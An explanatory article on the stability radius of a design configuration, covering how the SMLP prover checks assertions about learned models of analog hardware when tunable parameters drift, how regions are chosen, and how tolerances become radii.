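# The stability radius of a design configuration: verifying an assertion about a learned model when its tunable parameters may drift

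## Tunable systems, learned models and assertions

The stability radius of a design configuration is a distance from the values a designer has chosen for a device's tunable parameters. A requirement on the device must hold at those values and at every other permitted setting within that distance, because a manufactured device never matches its design exactly. The concept belongs to formal verification, the part of computer science concerned with proving that a program or circuit has a given property, rather than only testing it for failures. Engineers use the stability radius when they know a device's behaviour mainly through a model learned from data.

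*SMLP* (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2024) presents the Symbolic Machine Learning Prover, a tool built around this idea. Intel has used it to analyse and optimise analog hardware designs. The tool's check with a radius extends a simpler check in which the parameters stay fixed at the designer's chosen values.

### Knobs, inputs and outputs

On a printed circuit board, a copper trace can carry a fast signal from a transmitter in one chip to a receiver in another. Part of the signal reflects wherever the electrical impedance changes, and the board's insulating material absorbs some of the rest, so the distortion at the receiver depends on the board's geometry and materials. In *Buffer-Parameterized Machine Learning Surrogate Models for Cross-Technology Signal Integrity Analysis and Optimization*, Withöft, John and colleagues (2026) varied these properties. For the simplest board in their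 study, they varied the trace's width from 0.1 to 0.7 millimetres, its length from 10 to 100 millimetres, its thickness, the height of the insulating layer beneath it, and that layer's relative permittivity (a measure of how strongly the material responds to an electric field) from 3 to 5.

Engineers judge the received signal by overlaying the waveforms of many successive bits in one picture, the eye diagram. The open area in the middle separates the ones from the zeros, and its height and width measure signal quality. In a 2020 conference paper summarised by Signal Integrity Journal, Manukovsky, Shlepnev, Khasidashvili and colleagues instead used the channel operating margin, a single number in decibels that rates a whole link, with 3 dB as the pass/fail threshold.

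The designer chooses the trace width and the material before the board goes into operation. Such quantities are the system's knobs, and a configuration is one value for every knob. Inputs are the quantities that the environment sets while the device runs. For the board, one input could be clock jitter (small irregularities in the clock's timing). The outputs are the quantities the engineer cares about, here the eye height or the operating margin. The system is a function f(p, x) = y, where p stands for the knobs, x for the inputs and y for the outputs. Each of p, x and y may be a long list of values, which can be real numbers, whole numbers or categories.

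Whether a quantity is a knob depends on who sets it and when, not on its physical nature. Withöft and colleagues fed clock frequency, supply voltage and jitter into their models along with the trace dimensions, and the models treated them all alike. The difference appears only in the engineer's question, in which the designer picks one p and the requirement must then hold for every x that the environment might supply. A knob is also different from a "parameter" in the usual machine-learning sense, which is a weight inside the model that training adjusts. Training ends before this analysis starts, so the weights stay fixed.

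Simple rules of thumb about knobs often fail. In the case that Manukovsky and colleagues analysed, shorter links were not always better. Links with very short or very long board traces failed, while those with traces of middling length did much better. Checking only the shortest and longest traces would have given a misleading picture of the lengths in between.

### The learned model

An engineer can find f(p, x) for any single pair (p, x) by simulating the board or by building it and measuring, but has no formula for f to use in a proof. The engineer therefore samples the system at some thousands of pairs, records y for each, and trains a model M whose prediction M(p, x) is close to the recorded y. The engineer then analyzes M in place of the device, and results proved about M apply to the device only as far as the two agree.

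The most complex board studied by Withöft and colleagues has 44 design parameters, so trying every combination of just two values per parameter would take 2^44 simulations, about 17.6 trillion. They instead drew 100,000 training samples (4,000 for the simple board) by Latin hypercube sampling. In its basic form, this method divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are samples and uses each slice once, so even a small sample spreads across the full range of every parameter.

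Evaluating the trained model M takes far less time than running a simulation. For verification, it matters more that M is explicit, so that every operation between its inputs and its output can be written down and reasoned about. SMLP supports neural networks, tree-based models and polynomials.

Neural networks consist of simple units called neurons. In the definition that *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) uses, a neuron takes numbers z₁ to zₘ, forms the weighted sum s = c₁z₁ + … + cₘzₘ + b, and applies an activation function to s. In a ReLU unit (rectified linear unit) that function is

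max{s, 0},

which leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one by zero. A layer is a row of neurons that all read the same numbers, and a network passes the results of one layer on to the next. Since each ReLU unit either copies its sum or outputs zero, the whole network is linear in pieces. Fix which units are copying, and what remains is ordinary linear arithmetic. Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2022), in *Combining Constraint Solving and Bayesian Techniques for System Optimization*, worked with six networks of industrial origin, from Intel's Electrical Validation Lab, that model the signal integrity of transmitters and receivers on a channel to a peripheral device.

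A decision tree splits the space of knobs and inputs into boxes using comparisons, such as whether the trace is wider than 0.35 millimetres or the permittivity is below 4. It predicts a constant in each box, the average of the training outputs there, so its prediction jumps at the edge of a box even if the real device behaves smoothly. A random forest averages many such trees. Polynomials are the oldest of these choices for analog devices, dating back to the response surface methodology of 1951. The engineer fits the output as a sum of products and powers of the knobs and inputs.

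Which family predicts best depends on the data. Withöft and colleagues found that neural networks were the most accurate on large data sets, while Gaussian process regression, a statistical method outside the families listed above, did best when samples were few. Greater accuracy can also mean a larger formula for the prover to handle. Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2024) note in the *SMLP* user manual that a separate model for each output is likely to be more accurate than one model for all outputs, but gives a larger formula.

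*Selecting Stable Safe Configurations for Systems Modelled by Neural Networks* (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2020) comes with ten real data sets of this kind, five for receivers and five for transmitters. Each describes a device by a list of parameters and a single output. A few of the parameters are categories or whole numbers, and the rest are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

### Assertions, assumptions and ordinary verification

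An assertion is a condition that the engineer requires to hold, such as "the channel operating margin is at least 3 dB". Most assertions concern outputs, but they may also involve knobs and inputs. One example in the SMLP manual is (y₂³ + p₂)/2 > 6, where y₂ is an output and p₂ is a knob.

No link works under unlimited jitter, so the engineer also states the assumptions, written α(p, x), under which the assertion has to hold. They can be plain ranges, for instance that jitter stays below 5% of the clock period, or relations among several quantities, for instance that one input exceeds the sum of two others. For a learned model M, ranges can also restrict the check to the region that the samples covered, since no data ties M's predictions to the device outside it. If the assumptions contradict one another, no values satisfy them and any assertion would pass, so SMLP first checks that some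 permitted values exist.

Suppose now that the designer has chosen a configuration p*. Ordinary verification is the task of proving

for all x and y: if M(p*, x) = y and α(p*, x), then assert(p*, x, y).

The model M determines y once x is given, so y adds no freedom. The statement is therefore a claim about every permitted input x, and it is false if the assertion fails at even one of them.

A small example from the manual shows how much can hang on the assumptions. It has one knob p between −2 and 2, one input x between −1 and 1, and a model that a person can read at a glance:

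- y = 0 if p ≤ 0 and x ≤ 0,
- y = x if x > 0,
- y = p otherwise.

Let the assertion be y ≤ 0 and the chosen configuration p* = −1. The assertion fails because x = 0.5 gives y = 0.5. It holds if the engineer can justify the narrower assumption that x lies between −1 and 0.

A network with hundreds of units is too large to check by inspection, so the usual tool is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. Given a formula about numbers, the solver determines whether any values make it true and, if so, supplies them. To prove a statement about all inputs, one gives the solver the opposite: M(−1, x) = y, x is permitted, and y > 0. Under the wider assumption, the solver can return x = 0.5 and y = 0.5, a concrete failure that the engineer can inspect. Under the narrower one, it works through the cases of the model. The first gives y = 0, which contradicts y > 0. The second needs x > 0, which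 the assumption rules out. The third, once x > 0 is excluded, needs p > 0, but p is −1. Every case ends in a contradiction, which proves that no violating input exists. A ReLU network yields the same kind of argument with many more cases, since each unit may be copying its input or outputting zero. The general problem is NP-complete, as König (2025) notes in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, and it quickly becomes intractable in practice for large networks. Brauße and colleagues point out in the 2024 tool paper that most specialised verifiers for neural networks compute with rounded numbers, whose errors can accumulate. Their own tool can call solvers that calculate exactly, but these take longer, and the specialised verifiers scale to much larger problems.

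It may seem simpler to run M on a great many inputs, given how fast it is. A test that fails does settle the matter, because one violation refutes the assertion. A million passes do not prove it, since a continuous range contains infinitely many inputs and the model is free to misbehave between those tested. Three ReLU units are enough to build a narrow spike:

max{x − a + ε, 0} − 2·max{x − a, 0} + max{x − a − ε, 0}

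is zero everywhere except within ε of the point a, where it rises to a peak of height ε, and a large weight in the next layer can make that peak as tall as one likes. Put the spike at a = 0.505 with ε = 0.001, test x at every hundredth from 0 to 1, and all 101 tests miss it. Finer tests only help against wider spikes. Finitely many tests would amount to a proof if the engineer also had a guaranteed limit on how fast the output can change from one test point to the next, but such a limit is itself a statement about all inputs, and someone has to prove it. Sampling combined with statistics can make a failure look improbable, which is useful evidence and still falls short of a proof.

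### When the knobs move

So far we have assumed that the device is exactly at p*, but its actual parameters can differ. A trace designed at 0.30 millimetres may be manufactured at 0.29. In service, temperature and electromagnetic interference disturb the components, ageing changes them, and someone with access to the device may deliberately alter its settings. Devices with analog parts are especially sensitive to these effects.

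Brauße and colleagues observe in the manual that ordinary verification usually treats the knobs as already fixed and folds their values into the constraints, so the knobs no longer appear in the problem. In the formula above, p* is a constant. A proof for a trace 0.30 millimetres wide covers every permitted input, but only at that width. A board with a 0.29-millimetre trace could fail under an input that was harmless at 0.30, and no query in the original proof would have exposed the failure.

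## What the stability radius of a configuration is

To cover the 0.29-millimetre board as well, the engineer has to state which configurations count as close to the chosen one and require the assertion to hold at all of them.

### The stability region

Write p* for the chosen configuration and p' for a configuration that the device may really have. The stability region of p* is the set of all p' with

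‖p* − p'‖ ≤ r,

where r is the radius, a number that is zero or positive. The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that turns a list of differences (one per knob) into a single size. The whole condition has the short name θ(p*, p'), or θᵣ(p*, p') where the radius matters.

Several norms would do. Brauße and colleagues use the Chebyshev norm, which is simply the largest of the differences:

‖p* − p'‖ = max{|p*₁ − p'₁|, …, |p*ₖ − p'ₖ|}.

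The largest difference is at most r exactly when every difference is at most r, so each knob may be off by up to r regardless of the others. The region is a square of side 2r centered on p* for two knobs, a cube for three, and a box in general. The more familiar Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) gives a ball, in which a device that is off by the full r in one knob has to be exact in all the others. That is an odd assumption if the errors have separate causes.

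The gap between box and ball widens as knobs are added. A corner of the box lies at Euclidean distance r√k from the centre, where k is the number of knobs. The most complex board in the last section had 44 design parameters, which puts the corner at about 6.6r. A ball of radius r would exclude every board on which all 44 values are off by more than about 0.15r. The box is also easier for a solver to handle, because its constraints are linear inequalities, p*ᵢ − r ≤ p'ᵢ ≤ p*ᵢ + r, while the ball's constraint is quadratic.

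A single r makes sense only if the knobs share a scale. A deviation of 0.02 millimetres is about 7% of a trace width of 0.30 millimetres and 0.02% of a trace length of 100 millimetres, and permittivity is not a length at all. The usual remedy is a separate radius rᵢ for each knob, with the condition

|p*ᵢ − p'ᵢ| ≤ rᵢ for every i.

The region is still a box, but its sides are now unequal. Dividing each difference by its own rᵢ turns the region back into a ball of radius 1 in the Chebyshev norm, so an engineer can still grow or shrink the whole box by a single factor.

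Rescaling the data has a similar effect. If an engineer rescales the board's dimensions to lie between 0 and 1, as Brauße and colleagues did with most features of the Intel data sets, a radius of 0.05 means 0.03 millimetres for a width that runs from 0.1 to 0.7, and 4.5 millimetres for a length that runs from 10 to 100. Whoever sets the radius has to know which units the tool uses for it.

A radius can also be relative, in which case the condition on each knob is |p*ᵢ − p'ᵢ| ≤ ρ|p*ᵢ|, with ρ = 0.05 for a tolerance of 5%. In their 2022 paper, Brauße and colleagues mention a different relative radius, proportional to the norm of the whole vector p*. This works only when the knobs have values of similar size. For a trace 0.30 millimetres wide and 100 millimetres long, the Chebyshev norm is 100, so a 5% radius is 5 millimetres, and the region would include traces of negative width.

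θ need not come from a distance. Brauße and colleagues require only that θ is reflexive and can be written as a formula without "for all" or "there exists". Reflexive means that θ(p*, p*) is always true, so the region contains the chosen configuration. The region could be lopsided to fit an etching process that only makes traces narrower, or slanted to fit one that narrows two neighbouring traces by the same amount.

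The relation of lying in another configuration's region is not always symmetric. With a relative radius of 10%, the region of p* = 10 runs from 9 to 11 and contains 9, but the region of p* = 9 runs from 8.1 to 9.9 and does not contain 10.

Reflexivity is the only property of θ that the check requires. It ensures that p* is in its own region, so an assertion that holds throughout the region also holds at p*, and the stronger check can never pass where ordinary verification fails. The smallest reflexive relation is equality, where θ(p*, p') means p' = p*. Brauße and colleagues point out in the tool paper that the check then reduces to ordinary verification.

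### The definition of a stable configuration

With the region in place, the definition in the manual by Brauße and colleagues comes down to one formula. In the notation used so far, p* is a stable configuration for an assertion, at radius r, when

for all p', x and y: if θᵣ(p*, p') and α(p', x) and M(p', x) = y, then assert(p', x, y).

The chosen configuration p* is a constant and appears only once, as the centre of the region. The perturbed configuration p' takes every value in the region. The condition α(p', x) limits the check to cases where the assumptions hold at p' rather than at p*. The equation M(p', x) = y means that y is the output the learned model predicts for the device with its knobs at their actual settings, p'. If the assertion mentions a knob, as (y₂³ + p₂)/2 > 6 does, it also uses the perturbed value.

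A counterexample is now a pair of a permitted perturbed configuration and a permitted input for which the assertion fails. For the board, it might be a width of 0.29 millimetres and a particular amount of jitter. The assertion may still hold when either value is paired with a different one, and the definition covers every permitted pairing.

An assertion of the form "the output is at least T" can also be read as a condition on the worst output that any permitted perturbation can produce. Brauße and colleagues define this quantity as the minimal value of a function over the stability region of a point. The assertion "the operating margin is at least 3 dB" then holds throughout the region exactly when the worst margin is at least 3 dB. Their paper is about optimisation, so they look for the configuration with the highest worst value. Someone who only wants to check a given p* can use the same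 quantity to see how far the worst output is above T. Worst margins of 3.01 dB and 6 dB both pass, but the first exceeds the threshold by only 0.01 dB.

### Required radius and largest radius

People use "stability radius" for two different numbers. In SMLP it is the required radius, r, which the user writes into the specification before the check runs. The assertion must hold under every perturbation up to r, and the check returns either yes, or no with a counterexample. The next section covers how the user derives r from manufacturing tolerances.

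Mathematicians more often mean the largest radius, the answer to the question of how much perturbation a thing can bear. Poloni (2020), in *Nearest stable matrix*, puts it as how much noise one can add to a system ẋ = Ax while it stays stable, a control-theory notion that a later section takes up. For a configuration, the corresponding number is

R(p*) = the supremum of all r at which the assertion holds throughout the stability region of p*.

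The supremum is the smallest number that none of these radii exceeds. It is infinite if no permitted configuration violates the assertion. If the assertion fails at p*, no radius qualifies and R(p*) does not exist.

The required and the largest radius fit together because a pass at r implies a pass at every smaller radius s. The proof takes two lines:

- Suppose the assertion holds throughout the region of radius r, and let s ≤ r.
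- Any p' with ‖p* − p'‖ ≤ s also satisfies ‖p* − p'‖ ≤ r, so the assertion holds at p'.

The radii that pass therefore form an interval from 0 up to R(p*). If the check passes at radius r, R(p*) is at least r. If it finds a counterexample at distance d from p*, R(p*) is at most d, because every region of radius d or more contains that counterexample. Each run of the check raises the lower bound or lowers the upper bound on R(p*), and the search methods described later rely on this.

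The check may pass or fail at R(p*) itself. For example, suppose a model has one knob, y = p, and p* = −1. The assertion y ≤ 0 holds at r = 1, because y is at most 0 within that radius. The assertion y < 0 holds at every radius below 1 but fails at r = 1. R(p*) is 1 for both assertions.

When each parameter has its own radius, the two-line proof still works if every rᵢ shrinks or stays the same, but not if one grows while another shrinks. A box that allows 0.02 millimetres in width and 5 in length neither contains nor fits inside one that allows 0.03 and 4, so verifying the assertion on the first box doesn't show whether it holds on the second.

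For absolute radii, the triangle inequality also limits the effect of manufacturing error. If p* passes at radius r and the manufactured device is at q, a distance s ≤ r from p*, then q passes at radius r − s, because every configuration within r − s of q lies within r of p*. For example, if a trace designed at 0.30 millimetres passes with a radius of 0.03 and is manufactured at 0.29, it still has a margin of 0.02 millimetres for drift in service. The same inequality implies that, where R is finite, moving the design by some distance changes R by at most that distance.

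### An example by hand

The small model from the last section, which comes from the manual by Brauße and colleagues, is simple enough to find every radius without a solver. It has one knob p between −2 and 2 and one input x. The assertion is again y ≤ 0, and the assumptions keep x between −1 and 0. (If x could be positive, y would equal x there and break the assertion at every configuration, and there would be no radius to discuss.)

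For these inputs, the model computes y = max{p', 0}, a single ReLU unit applied to the perturbed knob p', so y does not depend on the input. The assertion fails exactly when p' is positive.

Now choose some p* ≤ 0. The region of radius r runs from p* − r to p* + r, and it contains a positive number exactly when p* + r > 0, that is, when r > |p*|. The largest radius is therefore

R(p*) = |p*|.

At p* = −1 the check passes for r = 1, because the largest value p' can reach is 0, where the output is still 0. At r = 1.01 it fails, and a solver could return p' = 0.005 with x = −0.5, where y = 0.005. At p* = 0 the largest radius is 0, because for any positive r the point p' = min(r/2, 1) is within reach and violates the assertion. Ordinary verification accepts both configurations, so it gives a designer no reason to prefer −1 to 0.

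In this example the violation just past the boundary is tiny, but it still counts as a failure. The radius measures how far the knobs can move before the assertion fails, and ignores the size of the violation. Relaxing the assertion to y ≤ 0.1 would add 0.1 to every one of these radii, and p* = 0 would become acceptable for a device that drifts by less than 0.1. When writing the assertion, the engineer has to decide whether values of y up to 0.1 are harmless for the device.

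### Specifications that empty the check

A specification with a positive radius can pass even though the tool checked only p*, as in ordinary verification, or only some of the configurations the engineer meant to cover.

One way to get a region that contains only p* is to use a relative radius at p* = 0, since any percentage of 0 is 0. In the example above, a relative radius of ρ allows a drift of ρ|p*| for any negative p*. This drift never exceeds the largest radius, |p*|, as long as ρ is at most 100%, so every p* ≤ 0 passes, however close it is to failure.

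| Chosen p* | Ordinary verification | Largest radius | Check with r = 0.5 | Check with relative radius 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | passes | 1 | passes | passes |
| −0.3 | passes | 0.3 | fails | passes |
| 0 | passes | 0 | fails | passes |
| 0.5 | fails | none | fails | fails |

A relative radius depends on where a knob has its zero, which is often an arbitrary result of the units. A 5% radius gives almost no tolerance to a temperature near 0 degrees Celsius, but nearly 14 degrees if the same temperature is expressed in kelvin. Normalisation can also move the zero. If trace widths from 0.1 to 0.7 millimetres are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the narrowest trace sits at 0 and a relative radius gives it no tolerance. An absolute radius avoids the problem. If the real tolerance is a percentage, the engineer can calculate it in the original units and enter the result as an absolute number.

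Integer knobs have a similar gap. The toy specification in the manual by Brauße and colleagues gives the knob p₁ a relative radius and the integer knob p₂ an absolute radius of 0.2. No other integer lies within 0.2 of p₂'s value, so p₂ stays fixed throughout the check, as it would for any radius below 1. The engineer may want this, since an integer setting stored in a register does not drift as the chip warms. But a reader of the specification could mistake the 0.2 for a tolerance that the check has tested.

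A radius suits categorical parameters even less, because the distance between categories has no meaning. In the data sets from Brauße and colleagues, a feature called Byte takes the values 0 to 7. A radius of 1 around Byte = 3 would include 2 and 4 but exclude 6 only because of how the categories were numbered. For such a parameter, the sensible region is usually either the chosen value alone, if it cannot change, or the full set of values it might be switched to.

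The hardest case to notice arises when a perturbed value falls outside a knob's legal range. Brauße and colleagues treat knob ranges as assumptions, and the definition applies the assumptions to p', so the check excludes such values. If the range for trace width ends at 0.70 millimetres and the designer picks exactly 0.70 with a radius of 0.02, the check covers widths from 0.68 to 0.70. The range does not constrain the factory, which may still deliver a board at 0.71.

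In the example, suppose an engineer knows that positive values of p are bad and so forbids them by narrowing the knob's range from [−2, 2] to [−2, 0]. Every configuration that fails the assertion is now outside the assumptions, so the choice p* = 0, which failed at every positive radius, passes at every radius. Narrowing the range has hidden the failures without changing the device or the model.

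There may be a good reason not to widen the range again. If the training samples stop at 0.70 millimetres, a prediction at 0.71 is extrapolation, and a proof about it would be little evidence about a real board. It is better to sample the device somewhat beyond the values a designer may choose, so that the model covers the drift too. If that isn't possible, the designer can keep p* at least r from the ends of the range, so that the whole region fits inside.

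A third option is to move the limit from the "if" part of the formula to the "then" part. The 2022 paper by Brauße and colleagues includes both placements. Their optimisation problem takes the minimum only over legal perturbed points, so illegal ones do not affect the result. They later note that safety constraints can instead be added to the condition that must hold throughout the region. A perturbation that leaves the legal set is then a counterexample, and the check fails. An engineer wants the second placement for a limit that the device itself must respect, such as a maximum safe voltage.

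SMLP's test that some permitted values exist would not catch any of these cases, since p* remains permitted in all of them. A separate query for each knob could catch them. The engineer takes the drift the device may really undergo, in its original units, and uses the solver to determine whether the region contains a permitted configuration with that knob moved up by the full amount, then does the same for a downward move. The query leaves out the learned model, so it should take little compute. If there is no such configuration for one of the moves, the check is missing part of the drift it should cover.

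### Grids and other limits on the choice

Some limits restrict which values the designer may choose but not where the device may drift. For example, a board shop might offer trace widths only in steps of 0.05 millimetres. The designer can then order 0.30 or 0.35 but nothing in between, while the finished trace can have any width near the one ordered. A list of allowed values for a knob is called a grid. SMLP puts such limits in a separate condition, η. In the tool paper, Brauße and colleagues evaluate η only at the chosen configuration.

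If the perturbed configuration also had to lie on the grid, the check would be trivial, as it is for an integer knob. With grid steps of 0.05 and a radius of 0.02, the only value the check would cover around 0.30 is 0.30 itself.

The tool's documentation is not quite consistent on whether a perturbed configuration p' must lie on the grid. In the manual, Brauße and colleagues give a formula that requires p' to satisfy only α, which would let it fall between grid values. Elsewhere they describe grids as constraints that "serve as assumptions". Read literally, that would make grids part of α, so p' would have to satisfy them too. The sample output points towards the first reading. SMLP rejects a configuration with p₁ = 3.0 because it conflicts with the grid, but it also reports a counterexample with p₁ = 7.5, which looks like a perturbation off the grid. This is only suggestive, because 7.5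 could have been one of the grid values in that run.

An engineer can use a small specification to test whether the tool restricts perturbed values to the grid. The specification has one knob with range [0, 1], a grid containing only 0 and 1, and an absolute radius of 0.5. The model is y = p, the chosen configuration is p* = 0, and the assertion is y ≤ 0.2. If the tool restricts perturbed values to the grid, only p' = 0 is within the radius and the check passes. If it lets them drift freely, it should return a counterexample such as p' = 0.4.

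## How noise and adversaries are modelled

An engineer who requires a radius of 0.02 millimetres needs to justify that number by what could move the device away from its design. Brauße and colleagues represent manufacturing variation, temperature, electromagnetic interference, ageing and deliberate tampering in the same way. The check covers every permitted p' in the stability region, whatever caused the deviation.

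Optimised designs need a stability check more than most, because optimisation usually pushes a design until it reaches a constraint. Fleck, Kommenda and colleagues examined published solutions to popular engineering design benchmarks and found that many quickly violated their constraints once the calculation included production inaccuracies.

### Where a disturbance enters

Brauße and colleagues (2022) cite Beyer and Sendhoff's 2007 survey of robust optimization, the search for designs that stay good when conditions deviate from the plan. Kruisselbrink's *Evolution strategies for robust optimization* (2012) largely follows that survey in sorting uncertainties by the part of the design problem they affect. Each of his five classes has a different place in the check.

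| Where the uncertainty enters | Example | Place in the check |
|---|---|---|
| Design variables | a trace comes out narrower than ordered | the perturbed configuration p' |
| Environmental parameters | the clock jitters | the input x, within the assumptions |
| Output | a simulator or learned model is inaccurate | none, unless the engineer adds a margin to the assertion |
| Constraints | "the temperature should not be too high" | the engineer has to choose a threshold |
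| Objectives | nobody has ranked two conflicting goals | none, because the configuration is already chosen |

The stability region covers only the design variables, or knobs, so the engineer has to express each physical disturbance as a change in some knob or model it another way. If the training data include temperature, for example, the learned model already predicts its effect, and temperature belongs among the inputs. Otherwise, the engineer can represent warming only through the knobs it shifts, such as the permittivity of the board.

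Interference is harder to model as parameter drift. Noise picked up at the receiver doesn't change trace width or permittivity, so there may be no p' that reproduces its effect. If there isn't, enlarging the radius would make the check stricter without covering the noise. The engineer would do better to train the model with noise amplitude as an input, or to require a larger operating margin, such as 4 dB where 3 dB would be enough on a quiet board.

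### What a region leaves out

Kruisselbrink also distinguishes three mathematical descriptions of an uncertain quantity. A fuzzy set gives each value a degree of plausibility between 0 and 1. An ordinary set contains only the possible values. A probability distribution also describes how likely the values are. The stability region is an ordinary set, so using it requires knowing the limits of the deviation but not how likely each deviation is within them.

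With a radius of 0.02 millimetres, a width error of 0.019 counts as much as one of 0.001, even if the factory almost never produces the larger error, and an error of 0.021 does not count. A box also cannot represent correlation. Even if two neighbouring traces always come out too narrow together, the box includes boards on which one is too narrow and the other too wide.

This treatment of drift also leaves out time. If the output depends only on the current knobs and inputs, a proof over the region covers a device whose configuration drifts within the region during service. But a counterexample doesn't show whether the failure occurs on the first day or after ten years of ageing. The learned model M(p, x) = y also has no memory, so if a circuit takes time to settle after a sudden dip in its supply voltage, its output during that time may not match the model's output for any constant p'.

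Models of noise often leave out likelihood because that information isn't available. Fuchs and Neumaier, in *Uncertainty modeling with clouds in autonomous robust design optimization*, name missing knowledge of distributions and correlations as a problem for traditional models of uncertainty. For example, a new product has no production history, and a supplier may state a tolerance without publishing the measurements behind it.

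*On the consideration of uncertainty in design* describes it as common practice in mechanical engineering to separate aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. The line is hard to draw in practice. For example, the width of a trace on a circuit board is random to the designer but known to a technician who measures the finished board. Kruisselbrink leaves the classification to the person who formulates the problem. He regards probabilities as the natural description for manufacturing errors and warns that a set, if used instead, should be tight, because very broad ranges make candidate designs impossible to compare.

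### From a tolerance to a radius

Manufacturing tolerances are the most direct source of a radius. *Study on the impact of uncertain design parameters on the perfomances* (2023) lists a range and a tolerance for each design parameter of an electric motor. The designer may set the slot angle between 2.47° and 3.27°, with a manufacturing tolerance of ±0.1°. Four other angles each have a range 2.63° wide and a tolerance of ±0.33°.

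These tolerances can serve as separate radii, one per knob. Each is also about an eighth of its knob's range, so if the engineer rescales every knob to lie between 0 and 1, a single absolute radius of 0.126 covers all five. A single relative radius would fit badly, since 0.1° is 3 to 4% of the slot angle while 0.33° is only about 0.7 to 1.2% of the others. Keeping the whole region inside the legal ranges excludes about an eighth of each range at either end. That leaves three quarters of each range and, across all five knobs, about 24% of the possible designs.

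The tolerance on a drawing may not cover everything that happens later. Suppose a board's permittivity can be off by 0.10 at manufacture, by another 0.05 through temperature and by another 0.05 through ageing. In the worst case the three add up, so the radius has to be 0.20. If the figures are instead three standard deviations of independent random errors, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares,

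√(0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.12.

This smaller radius would be wrong for ageing that always shifts permittivity in the same direction. Such a shift does not average to zero, so the engineer should add it in full.

If the factory measures every part and scraps those outside ±0.02 millimetres, the tolerance is a hard limit, and a proof with that radius covers manufacturing variation in every board that ships. More often, the tolerance summarises how much the parts vary. A common model of this variation is a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, in which a value lies within 3σ of the mean with probability 0.9973.

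Now take n knobs with independent Gaussian errors centred on p*, and give each a radius of 3σ in its own units. The device lies in the box only if every knob is within its radius, which has probability

0.9973ⁿ.

If the check passes on the box, the learned model can violate the assertion only at configurations outside it, so the probability that the assertion holds for every permitted input is at least 0.9973ⁿ, where n is the number of knobs. This bound is about 97.3% for 10 knobs and 94.7% for 20. The actual probability may be much higher, since many configurations outside the box may also satisfy the assertion. Where a knob's legal range cuts off part of the box, only the part inside the range counts towards the bound.

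Independence matters less here than one might expect. Each knob is outside its radius with probability 0.0027, so the probability that at least one of them is outside can never exceed 0.0027n, however the errors are correlated. The resulting bound is almost the same:

| Knobs | Radius 3σ, independent errors | Radius 3σ, any correlation | Radius 4σ, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.3% | 97.3% | 99.94% |
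| 20 | 94.7% | 94.6% | 99.87% |
| 44 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 99.72% |

The most complex board described earlier has 44 knobs. With a radius of 3σ, more than a tenth of such boards could lie outside the box, and a radius of 4σ reduces that to about 0.3%.

Two other assumptions matter much more. The first is that the errors centre on p*. If every knob's mean is instead one standard deviation off target, the probability of staying within 3σ of p* falls to 97.7% per knob, and to 79% for ten independent knobs. The second is that the errors follow a bell curve. For an arbitrary distribution with the same σ, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that a value lies within 3σ of its mean with probability at least 8/9, or 31% for ten independent knobs. An engineer who quotes 97.3% therefore relies on production data that show both the centre and the tails of the distribution.

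### Corners, ellipsoids and slanted regions

A box is a conservative model of independent errors because it includes corners where every knob is at its extreme at once. With ten independent Gaussian knobs, the probability that all ten are more than 2σ from their design values is below one in ten trillion, but a counterexample in such a corner still makes the check fail.

Counterexamples often lie at the corners of the box. An output that is linear in the knobs reaches its highest and lowest values over a box at corners. For example, a board might have ten insulating layers, each with an independent thickness error of standard deviation 0.01 millimetres, and an assertion that limits the total thickness. Over the 3σ box, the total can be off by 10 × 0.03 = 0.30 millimetres. But the standard deviation of the total is √10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.032 millimetres, so three standard deviations come to 0.095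 millimetres. To pass the check, the designer has to leave more than three times the margin needed to cover three standard deviations of the total.

An ellipsoid removes the corners. For independent errors it consists of all p' with

(p'₁ − p*₁)²/σ₁² + … + (p'ₙ − p*ₙ)²/σₙ² ≤ c²,

and its surface joins points that are equally likely under the Gaussian model. To hold the same 97.3% of devices as the 3σ box, an ellipsoid in ten dimensions needs c ≈ 4.5. The greatest error in total thickness is then 4.5 × √10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.14 millimetres, less than half the figure for the box.

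The ellipsoid suits assertions on which many small errors accumulate, provided the solver can handle its quadratic constraint. It is less suitable when an assertion depends almost entirely on one layer. The ellipsoid extends to 4.5σ along any single knob, compared with 3σ for the box, so such an assertion needs 50% more margin with the ellipsoid than with the box.

Correlated errors call for a region of another shape. Suppose the same etching bath shapes two neighbouring traces. Each may be off by up to 0.03 millimetres, but their errors never differ by more than 0.005. The engineer can add the condition

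|(p'₁ − p*₁) − (p'₂ − p*₂)| ≤ 0.005

to the box. This leaves a slanted strip with about 16% of the original square's area. If the assertion depends on the two widths matching, the full square could fail it at boards the process cannot make. The extra condition is linear, like those that define the box.

Diehl, in *Robust Optimization*, points out that a unit ball can represent every ellipsoidal uncertainty. One writes p' = p* + Aw, where w ranges over the ball and the matrix A stretches and rotates it. If w ranges over a box instead, p' ranges over a slanted box. When A is invertible, the engineer can write this slanted box as linear inequalities in p', which SMLP accepts.

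Whether to narrow the region depends on the evidence for the correlation. *Distributional Uncertainty and Adaptive Decision-Making in System Co-design* (2026), which covers the design of systems such as drones, treats tolerances as independent when they have separate physical origins, such as those of a motor and a battery. When the two share a cause, such as ambient temperature, independence fails and the paper makes the shared quantity a common parameter of both components. For a learned model, this means making temperature an input. Doing so is usually safer than using a slanted region, because the model itself then represents the link between the components. A slanted region based on a mistaken correlation excludes real devices that a plain box of the right size would include.

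### Adversaries

The coverage calculation gives no assurance against an attacker. The 97.3% probability of landing in the box assumes that errors occur without regard to the assertion, whereas an attacker looks for configurations that violate it. The attacker needs only one such configuration, even if they make up a billionth of the possible settings. An attacker with a copy of the learned model can search for one with the same kind of solver the engineer uses.

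Attackers can target many parts of a system, and security researchers have shown that tampering with a chip's supply voltage or clock frequency can cause faults in its computations. The radius therefore has to come from a limit on what the attacker can change. For example, a voltage regulator may have a hardware stop that software can't override, or a setting may be stored in memory that locks when the device starts. If a knob has no such limit, its region has to cover every value the attacker can reach, and its legal range in the specification has to be at least as wide.

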